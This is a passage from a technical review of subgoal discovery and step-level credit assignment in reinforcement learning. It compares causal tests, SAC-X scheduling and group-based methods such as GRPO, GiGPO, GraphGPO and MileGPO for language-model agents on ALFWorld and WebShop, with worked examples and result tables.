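H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If X adds no information, the value is zero. Zhao and colleagues keep a link only if the value is above 0.05, a threshold they chose for their tasks in a separate experiment.

For the lamp, the value is 0.066 (using natural logarithms) if Z is left out, and zero if Z is the agent's competence. The test works like the comparison within competence levels, so it has the same weakness. It assumes that the data include every relevant cause, but a Minecraft log does not include competence.

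The test worked very well when the variables were available. In a task that ends with smelting iron, CDHRL's graph averaged 21.4 errors and D3HRL's averaged 3.4 when all effects were immediate. With delays of up to four steps, CDHRL's graph averaged 24 errors and D3HRL's averaged 2.

Zhao and colleagues found that CDHRL was ahead of D3HRL at first, because false, indirect links led it to explore later stages of the task sooner. It then fell behind, and they attribute its worse final performance to its inaccurate graph, which made subgoal training more complex. D3HRL also handles delays differently, so the false links may not account for the whole gap. Still, someone who compared the two only early in training could have wrongly concluded that the false links were an advantage.

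### Causal capacity, which leaves out the task

A subgoal can be causal in some sense without causing success at the task. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, look for states in which the agent's choice of action has a large influence on what happens next. They define the causal capacity of a state s as

C(s) = H(S′ | S = s)

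where S′ is the next state when the agent acts at random. At a crossroads with four equally likely exits, the capacity is log 4, or 1.39. In a corridor where the agent can go only forward or back, it is log 2, or 0.69. The method picks states with high capacity as subgoals, which in a maze are mostly junctions.

This measure requires no successes, so it is available from the start of training. In two simulated mazes and two simulated buildings, adding it to TD3, a standard learning algorithm, raised the average success rate at least 25% above that of the other methods Yu and colleagues tested. They also gave the agent a potential-based reward tied to the subgoals. Performance dropped sharply without the network that predicts which subgoal to aim for next.

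But the formula does not include the task. If a green key and a blue key lie in similar places, the tiles next to them have the same causal capacity, although only one key opens the door. Randomness can also inflate the measure. A tile that throws the agent in a random direction has high capacity even if the agent's choice of action there makes no difference. Causal capacity could supply good candidate subgoals in navigation tasks, but something else has to determine which of them matter for a given instruction.

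### SAC-X's scheduler as an experiment

An older method directly tests a subgoal's effect on the main task. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) trained robot arms on tasks such as stacking objects and tidying a table, with a reward only for the finished result. For their system, SAC-X, they also wrote simple auxiliary tasks, such as touching something, moving an object or bringing two objects close together. The agent learns a separate policy for each.

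A scheduler runs one policy for 150 steps, then chooses another. It rates each choice by the main task's return from that point on, whatever the auxiliary task itself earned. If Q is the average main return after choosing a task, given the scheduler's earlier choices in the episode, the scheduler chooses that task with a probability proportional to

exp(Q/η)

where η controls how strongly it favours the best option. With η = 0.2, it chooses a task with Q = 0.6 about seven times as often as one with Q = 0.2. At the start, when every main return is zero, it chooses all tasks equally often.

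This works as an intervention because the scheduler determines what the agent does. In the lamp example, when the agent was competent, it visited the lamp more often. If a scheduler sent it there at random, the main return would not improve. Once SAC-X's scheduler has learned preferences, its choices are not fully random. But they do not depend on the current state of the world, so it cannot favour a task just because the episode is already going well. Riedmiller and colleagues also tested a version that always chooses at random, which is closer to a proper experiment.

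The main policy's improvement during training can still distort the ratings. If the scheduler runs the lamp task mostly late in training, when the main policy is better, an average over all episodes will overrate that task. The scheduler has to give more weight to recent episodes or compare tasks it ran during the same period.

The ratings also reflect more than whether a subgoal causes success, because they include the effects of the 150 steps that the auxiliary policy used and the position in which it left the arm. Moving an object may be useful only because the arm ends up close enough to lift it. The ratings are still reasonable for deciding what to practise next, but they do not show that the object had to move.

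A useless auxiliary task in SAC-X also does less damage than a useless bonus can do in other methods. Its reward trains only that task's policy, so it wastes time but doesn't change the main policy's reward.

### When an intervention is worth its cost

Testing every subgoal by experiment would take many episodes. If the agent succeeds about half the time, 200 episodes with a subgoal and 200 without it give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Testing PutNext-Room's 36 candidates this way would take 14,400 episodes for one instruction and 4.4 million for all 306. The total for all 306 is more than BabyAI agents needed in 2018 to learn a similar one-room task.

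The tests are also least informative when the agent rarely succeeds, which is when it most needs guidance. If it succeeds once in 2,500 episodes on average, there is an 85% chance that 400 episodes will contain no successes. HRC partly avoids this problem by first testing whether one subgoal makes the next reachable, which it can observe long before the agent reaches the final goal.

Using ordinary episodes to discard most candidates, then intervening only on the few that remain, would take less work. A simulator can reduce the work further by starting the agent with the key in hand, which avoids training a separate policy to fetch it. Restarting from a saved state also keeps the agent's competence and the layout the same, and some methods for language-model agents compare attempts this way.

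Random layouts remove some of these correlations on their own. They removed the false link between keys and health in Volodin and colleagues' experiment, and they help ELLA for the same reason. But they would not remove the correlation in the lamp example, because a competent agent might still find the lamp more often than a less competent one, wherever it was.

Many spurious bonuses are not worth testing for. If the lamp is on the agent's usual path, the bonus barely diverts it, and ELLA subtracts the bonus after a success. A bonus for an accompanying subgoal can even help. Rewarding the agent for reaching a blue ball beside the door leads it to the door, although the ball has no effect of its own.

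That help lasts only while the ball stays beside the door. Suppose an agent normally succeeds at step 30 of 128, for a BabyAI reward of 0.79, and has learned to make a four-step detour to a lamp. The detour lowers its reward to 0.76, which is easy to overlook. If someone moves the lamp so that the detour takes 60 steps, the reward falls to 0.37. An agent that is still learning could stop making the detour, but one whose training has ended would keep making it and getting the lower reward. The risk is greater for methods that, unlike ELLA, let the agent keep the bonus after a success.

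None of the experiments with these methods measures this loss directly. Volodin and colleagues changed the agent's behaviour and checked whether the causal model was correct, while Zhao and colleagues compared success rates in the environment where the agents had trained. To measure the loss, researchers could train one group of agents with a bonus for a useless object and another group without the bonus, then move the object and compare how far each group's success rate fell.

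## Finding milestones in the training of language-model agents

Like an agent facing a locked door, a language-model agent that shops on a website or tidies a simulated kitchen takes dozens of steps before it gets a single reward. Most recent experiments use two test environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld describes household tasks in text, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cupboard, and usually allows 50 steps. WebShop simulates an online shop with over a million products, where the agent must search, open a product, select options such as size and colour, and buy what the instruction asks for.

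Researchers rarely supply a list of candidate subgoals for language-model agents' tasks, or a way to detect when each subgoal is completed. Most of their methods select milestones from the states the agent reached, using the outcomes of its attempts to identify which states matter.

### One verdict for every step

The usual starting point is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. The agent attempts the same task several times, usually eight. If R is the reward for one attempt, the advantage of that attempt is

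A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58, and it assigns an attempt's advantage to every step of that attempt. Unlike PPO, GRPO does not need a second network to estimate values.

If all eight attempts in a group end the same way, every advantage is zero. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop in the first round of training.

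GRPO has a different problem with groups that contain both successful and failed attempts. It discourages useful steps in the failed attempts and encourages useless steps in the successful ones. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* that, early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress and about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

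### GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state

When an agent attempts the same task several times, its attempts often pass through the same state, such as a web page or a spot in a room. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeated states to compare actions. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions the agent took from a given state and computes the discounted return that followed each one. An action's step advantage is its return minus the average return for that state, and one version also divides this difference by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds the step advantage to the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt.

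In one example, two attempts reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the second, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the returns are 0.95 for opening the first item, 0.86 for opening the second and 0 for "next page". These returns rank the actions correctly, but opening the wrong item gets almost as high a return as opening the right one because the agent recovered from the mistake. Both returns are well above the average of 0.60, so GiGPO's step advantage reinforces both actions.

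With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, GiGPO raised the success rate on ALFWorld from GRPO's 72.8% to about 86%, and on WebShop from 56.8% to between 65% and 67%, depending on the version. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training round.

The comparison assumes that two visits to the same page are equivalent. A language model also reads a record of its recent steps, so its input can differ even when the page is the same. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that ignoring this difference can bias the estimated advantages, and groups steps by their recent history as well as their current state.

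### GraphGPO, which measures the distance to success

Cheng and colleagues' method, GraphGPO, merges all attempts at a task into one graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each step the agent took is an arrow. The distance d(s) is the smallest number of steps from state s to a successful end, along arrows from any of the attempts. A step that leads to state s′ earns

R = r · ω^(d(s′) + 1)

where r is the reward for success and ω is a number between 0 and 1. GraphGPO then compares the steps that leave the same state, as GiGPO does. If no path leads from s′ to success, it uses the largest finite distance in the graph plus one.

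In the shopping example, the first item's page is one step from success, while the second item's page is three steps away because the agent has to go back, open the first item and buy it. With r = 1 and ω = 0.2, opening the right item earns 0.04 and opening the wrong one earns 0.0016, which is now below the average for that page. A good step in a failed attempt can also earn credit if another attempt reached success from there.

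Distance does not measure how likely success is. A page one step from success has the same distance whether 90% or 10% of the attempts that reached it succeeded. In *MileGPO*, distance gave both actions equal credit in 54% of the pairs of actions taken from the same state in ALFWorld, and in 73% of those in WebShop.

### How MileGPO scores milestones and traps

MileGPO starts from the same merged graph and adds credit for approaching certain states. A milestone candidate is any state before the end that a successful attempt visited. Its first score is

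S(v) = max(p(v) − p, 0) + m(v) + 0.25 · C(v)

Here p is the success rate of the whole group, p(v) is the success rate of the attempts that visited state v, and m(v) is the share of successes that visited v. C(v), between 0 and 1, measures how many arrows enter or leave v. The first term, the difference in success rates, separates a key from a start room, but the second term favours the start room.

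A trap is a state that appears only in failures, and either in several of them or repeatedly in one. Its score is

T(v) = max(f(v) − f, 0) + 0.25 · n(v) · L(v)

where f is the group's failure rate, f(v) is the rate among attempts that visited v, n(v) is the share of failures that visited it, and L(v) is the average number of times an attempt came back to it.

MileGPO scales the scores so that the highest milestone and the highest trap each have a score of 1. Every state s then gets a milestone potential

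Φ(s) = largest value of S(v) · 0.2^d(s,v) over all milestones v

where d(s,v) is the number of steps from s to v. Being at a milestone counts fully, being one step away counts for a fifth, and so on. A trap potential Ψ(s) works the same way. The credit for a step from s to s′ is

10 · 0.2^d(s′) + 2.5 · [max(Φ(s′) − Φ(s), 0) − 0.25 · max(Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), 0)]

The first part is GraphGPO's credit in a slightly different form. The second rewards movement towards milestones and penalises movement towards traps.

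Before applying this formula, MileGPO revises the milestone scores using two further pieces of evidence. One is local progress, which is higher if a step into the milestone shortened the distance to success, if attempts that visited the milestone did better than average, and if the step did not lead to failure more often than its alternatives. The other compares sibling branches, meaning different steps from the same state. The branch margin is the success rate of attempts that took one branch minus the average success rate of the other branches. If b(v) and g(v) are the scaled branch and progress scores, the revised score is

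S(v) · (1 + b(v) + g(v))

A milestone without enough support loses half its score on WebShop and all of it on ALFWorld. What counts as support also differs, so this part needs separate settings for each environment.

### A small worked graph

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to buy a certain shirt for under $40. It succeeds in three of the four attempts where it includes the price limit in its search, and in one of the four where it doesn't. In all four failures, it opens the same wrong shirt. Opening the right shirt and buying it count as one step here, to keep the graph small.

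| State | Attempts | Successes | Steps to success | First score | Revised score, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search box | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.4 |
| Results with price limit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Results without price limit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The page of the wrong shirt is a trap. Both results pages are one step away from it and one step away from success, so distance cannot tell the two searches apart. With MileGPO's WebShop settings, the credit for each search is:

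| Credit based on | Search with limit | Search without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Distance and unweighted milestones | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Distance and milestones weighted by first score | 2.07 | 1.90 |
| Distance and milestones weighted by revised score | 3.40 | 1.90 |

Unweighted milestones do not break the tie, because each of the three pages appears in at least one successful attempt, so they all count equally. Weighting them helps only slightly, because the search box appears in every successful attempt and scores almost as high as the better results page. Moving from the search box to that page therefore brings little gain. The revision solves this because no step leads into the search box, so it gets no credit for progress or for being the better branch. With the ALFWorld settings, the search box's score would fall to zero.

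Eight attempts are not much evidence, however. If both searches led to success half the time, they would still differ by at least two successes in 29% of groups of eight, by chance alone.

### What the weighting contributes

The MileGPO experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 300 updates and reran GiGPO and GraphGPO under the same conditions. The table shows success rates in percent, including those of two reduced versions of MileGPO.

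| Method | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, rerun | 90.2 | 76.2 |
| GraphGPO, rerun | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| Unweighted milestones | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| Milestones weighted by first score | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| Complete MileGPO | 94.6 | 78.6 |

With unweighted milestones, the agent performed slightly worse than with GraphGPO, which has no milestones. Apparently, a state's appearance in a successful attempt is poor evidence that it matters. Most of the improvement over unweighted milestones came from the first weighting on WebShop and from the revision on ALFWorld. The experiment removed local progress and branch comparison together, so it does not show which one helped.

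These differences are small relative to the size of the test. The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so MileGPO's lead over GraphGPO is about four tasks, and the gap between GraphGPO and unweighted milestones is about two. Each method had one training run. The three random seeds behind the averages apply only to testing, so the published margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

Results for the same method also vary widely from paper to paper. These are WebShop success rates with the same base model:

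| Method | Feng and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | MileGPO experiments | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.8 | 71.4 | not rerun | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 65.0 to 67.4 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 66.1 |
| GraphGPO | not available | 78.7 | 74.8 | 73.8 |

GRPO's results differ by more than 14 points between columns, far more than MileGPO's lead over GraphGPO. Cheng and colleagues' own figure for GraphGPO is level with MileGPO's 78.6. Differences in training length and test tasks may explain much of this variation, so only comparisons within one column are meaningful.

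A replay of recorded WebShop attempts in the MileGPO experiments provides some direct evidence that the weights improve credit. It included 569 pairs of steps that started from the same state, had equal credit under GraphGPO and belonged to attempts with opposite outcomes. Unweighted milestones ranked the step from the successful attempt higher in 17.0% of the pairs, and weighted ones did so in 26.5%. In one pair, the agent searched with the right price limit in one attempt and with a range of $40 to $50 in the other. The replay left out the final revision, which might have resolved more of the ties.

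### Neither causal nor policy-invariant

The MileGPO paper acknowledges that its branch score does not estimate a causal effect. All eight attempts come from the same version of the agent, so differences in skill between agents can't confound the score. But the attempts can still differ in the agent's earlier actions and the record they leave. For example, an agent that has already found the right size may be more likely both to take a certain branch and to succeed.

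The paper also states that MileGPO's credit is not policy-invariant. The formula ignores any fall in potential, whereas potential-based shaping would subtract it. In the worked graph, moving from the search box to the better results page raises the milestone potential by 0.6, and going back subtracts nothing in that part of the formula. This is less dangerous than it was for the bicycle rider, because MileGPO compares each step with alternatives from the same state and does not add up the credit over an attempt. Going back also increases the distance to success, which lowers its credit. Still, the step with the most credit is not guaranteed to be the one most likely to lead to success.

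### When attempts share no states or no successes

In BabyAI, "go to the red ball" is the same subgoal in every layout and for every instruction, whereas a MileGPO milestone is one particular page or room description within one task. MileGPO calculates milestones afresh from each group of attempts. *TIGPO* (2026) keeps each task's graph across updates, which provides more evidence, but only about that task.

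States also have to recur. In ALFWorld and WebShop, about 74% of steps start from a state that several attempts share. In open conversation, two attempts soon differ in their wording and never return to the same state. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applied GiGPO and GraphGPO to dialogue, where unmatched turns received only the credit for the whole conversation. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states that are similar rather than identical. This would find more matches, but it could treat two product pages as the same when only one offers the right size.

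If every attempt fails, the graph has no successful end, so MileGPO has no milestones. *ProCredit* (2026) avoids this problem in tasks with several acceptance checks by also running those checks on intermediate states. If a task requires the agent to create a calendar entry and send an invitation, an attempt that only creates the entry still gets some reward. The checks provide a list of subgoals and a way to detect each one, but someone has to write them first.

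Fan and colleagues instead use a general-purpose model to estimate how likely it is that each step made progress. A step gets more credit the further its estimate is above the group's average. Adding this method to GRPO raised the success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on familiar ALFWorld rooms and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop.

In WebShop, an untrained agent often selects wrong options and buys wrong products, so the model gave low scores to selecting and buying, and high scores to searching and going back. Using these scores directly as rewards would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less, although it can succeed only by buying. Fan and colleagues therefore compare each step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases. The credit then ranks purchases against each other, and the final outcome determines whether buying is worthwhile. They caution that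 this credit is also not potential-based and can change the learned policy.

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a training loop like ELLA's, but with types of error in place of subgoals. First, GPT-5.6 Sol labels the errors in the untrained agent's attempts to produce a fixed list of error types. The agent then learns to diagnose its own attempts, and must quote the step where each error occurred. A regression estimates how strongly each error type is associated with failure among attempts at the same task. These estimates, which are updated every ten rounds from recent attempts, set the size of the penalties. Because the system can apply penalties even when all attempts fail, 95% of groups of attempts in ALFWorld provided a usable signal, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO.

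Zhu and colleagues also tested how well each method locates mistakes. A separate language model marked the decisive error in each failed attempt, and the researchers checked how high each method's penalties ranked that step. A method scores 1 for ranking it first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on. FAULT averaged 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random order 0.266. GiGPO's large gains over GRPO therefore do not seem to depend on finding the decisive error. FAULT's diagnoser learned from a language model, so its higher score may be partly due to language models agreeing about what counts as an error.

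When both methods started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, FAULT's success rate on ALFWorld tasks was 10.4 percentage points higher than GiGPO's. On question answering with a search engine, where attempts are much shorter, FAULT scored 2.7 points lower.

### Reward models learned from final outcomes

One can also train a separate model to score individual steps, instead of comparing attempts afresh in every group. Wang and colleagues introduced Math-Shepherd in 2023 as a way to train such a model without human labels. To label a step in a mathematical solution, it has a language model complete the solution from that point several times. Depending on the version, the step either counts as good if any completion reaches the right answer or is labeled with the share of completions that do.

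The labels measure whether the model can still succeed after the step, so a wrong step can get a good label if the model recovers from it. Suppose the model recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its completions. With eight completions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and in that case the first version would label the step good. A correct step can also get a bad label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

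*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labeling steps by completing the attempt several times from each one produced worse reward models than using labels from human annotators or a language-model judge. Part of the reason is that a model sometimes reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. Keeping only the examples on which the completions and the judge agreed improved the training data. The method is also difficult to use with agents because it requires returning to the same point several times, which is impossible after an agent has, for example, sent a real email.

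PRIME, by Cui and colleagues (2025), avoids both step labels and repeated completions. It trains a reward model on whole answers, using only whether each was correct, and keeps training it while the policy learns. The reward for each token is

β · log(probability under the reward model / probability under a reference model)

where β sets the scale. Training adjusts the reward model so that the sum of these rewards predicts whether the answer is correct. The relevance estimate is therefore online, as in ELLA, but it covers tokens instead of named subgoals. The training target constrains only the sum, so a phrase that often appears in correct answers can earn reward without having helped.

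This interpretation of the ratio as a reward works when a model writes text by itself. It breaks down when a website or a customer can respond unpredictably, as Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. They prove that the ratio still has a useful meaning. If reinforcement learning has found the best policy, subject to a penalty for moving away from the reference model, then

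β · log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

equals the advantage of the action. They call this the progress advantage. If training has raised the probability of opening a certain product from 20% to 60%, the progress advantage of opening it is β · log 3, or 1.1β. No further training is necessary, because both models already exist.

Oh and colleagues used the score to choose the best of eight attempts. With Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop, the chosen attempts succeeded on 42.0% of tasks, compared with 26.4% for a random choice. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 49.0% of tasks. They did not use the score as a reward for training, which would be riskier because real training does not find the best policy. If an agent has learned a useless habit, the trained model is more likely than the reference model to repeat it, so the habit raises the score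 as if it were progress.

### Testing a step by running the agent again

A simulator allows a more direct test, because researchers can restore an earlier point in an attempt and have the agent continue from there many times. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this with an ALFWorld attempt in *ProAS*. From one fixed state, the agent succeeded in 82% of 50 continuations. When they inserted four useless steps into its record, without changing anything in the room, it succeeded in only 58%. This 24-point drop has a margin of error of about 17 points and comes from a single attempt. But it suggests that a useless step can harm a language-model agent just by remaining in the text the agent reads, which is another difference from a grid world with a lamp that has no effect.

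Ding and colleagues also took a failed attempt and, at each of four points, forbade the action the agent had taken and let it continue from there. When the forbidden action had started a run of 47 unproductive steps, 24% of continuations succeeded. For runs of 23, 11 and 4 steps, the figures were 16%, 10% and 0%. They conclude that training should penalise an action more heavily the more unproductive steps follow it. But the actions that started longer runs also came earlier, when the agent had more steps left to recover, so the test does not separate the harm an action does from the effect of the time remaining.

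Continuing from a changed step also introduces new randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that when an agent redoes one decision, it also redoes every later one, and any of them may change the outcome. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for replacements that turn a failed run into a success. A single success after a replacement is weak evidence that the replacement caused it, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try without any change.

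Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use repeated continuations as part of training. In their system, PROVER, a language model compares successful and failed attempts and proposes a short stretch of a successful one that may have made the difference. PROVER then restores the state before that stretch and the state after it, and runs the agent several times from each. The estimated value of the stretch is

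Δ = success rate from after the stretch − success rate from before it

If Δ is positive, PROVER adds a multiple of it to the advantage of every step in the stretch. The language model only proposes which stretch to test, so a plausible but useless proposal uses some computing time but should receive little credit. Δ is also near zero for a stretch that the agent would have completed anyway, even a necessary one such as leaving the starting tile in BabyAI.

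Discarding negative estimates biases the credit upward when there are few continuations. If a stretch has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time from both its start and its end, eight continuations from each would produce an average credit of about 0.10 by chance, because only positive errors count. Keeping the negative estimates would remove this bias.

PROVER had the best average results across ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task. In relative terms, its average was 9.9% higher than GRPO's with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% higher with a 4-billion-parameter model. It also did better than a version of GRPO that used the same number of extra attempts for ordinary training, so the gain did not come only from running the agent more often.
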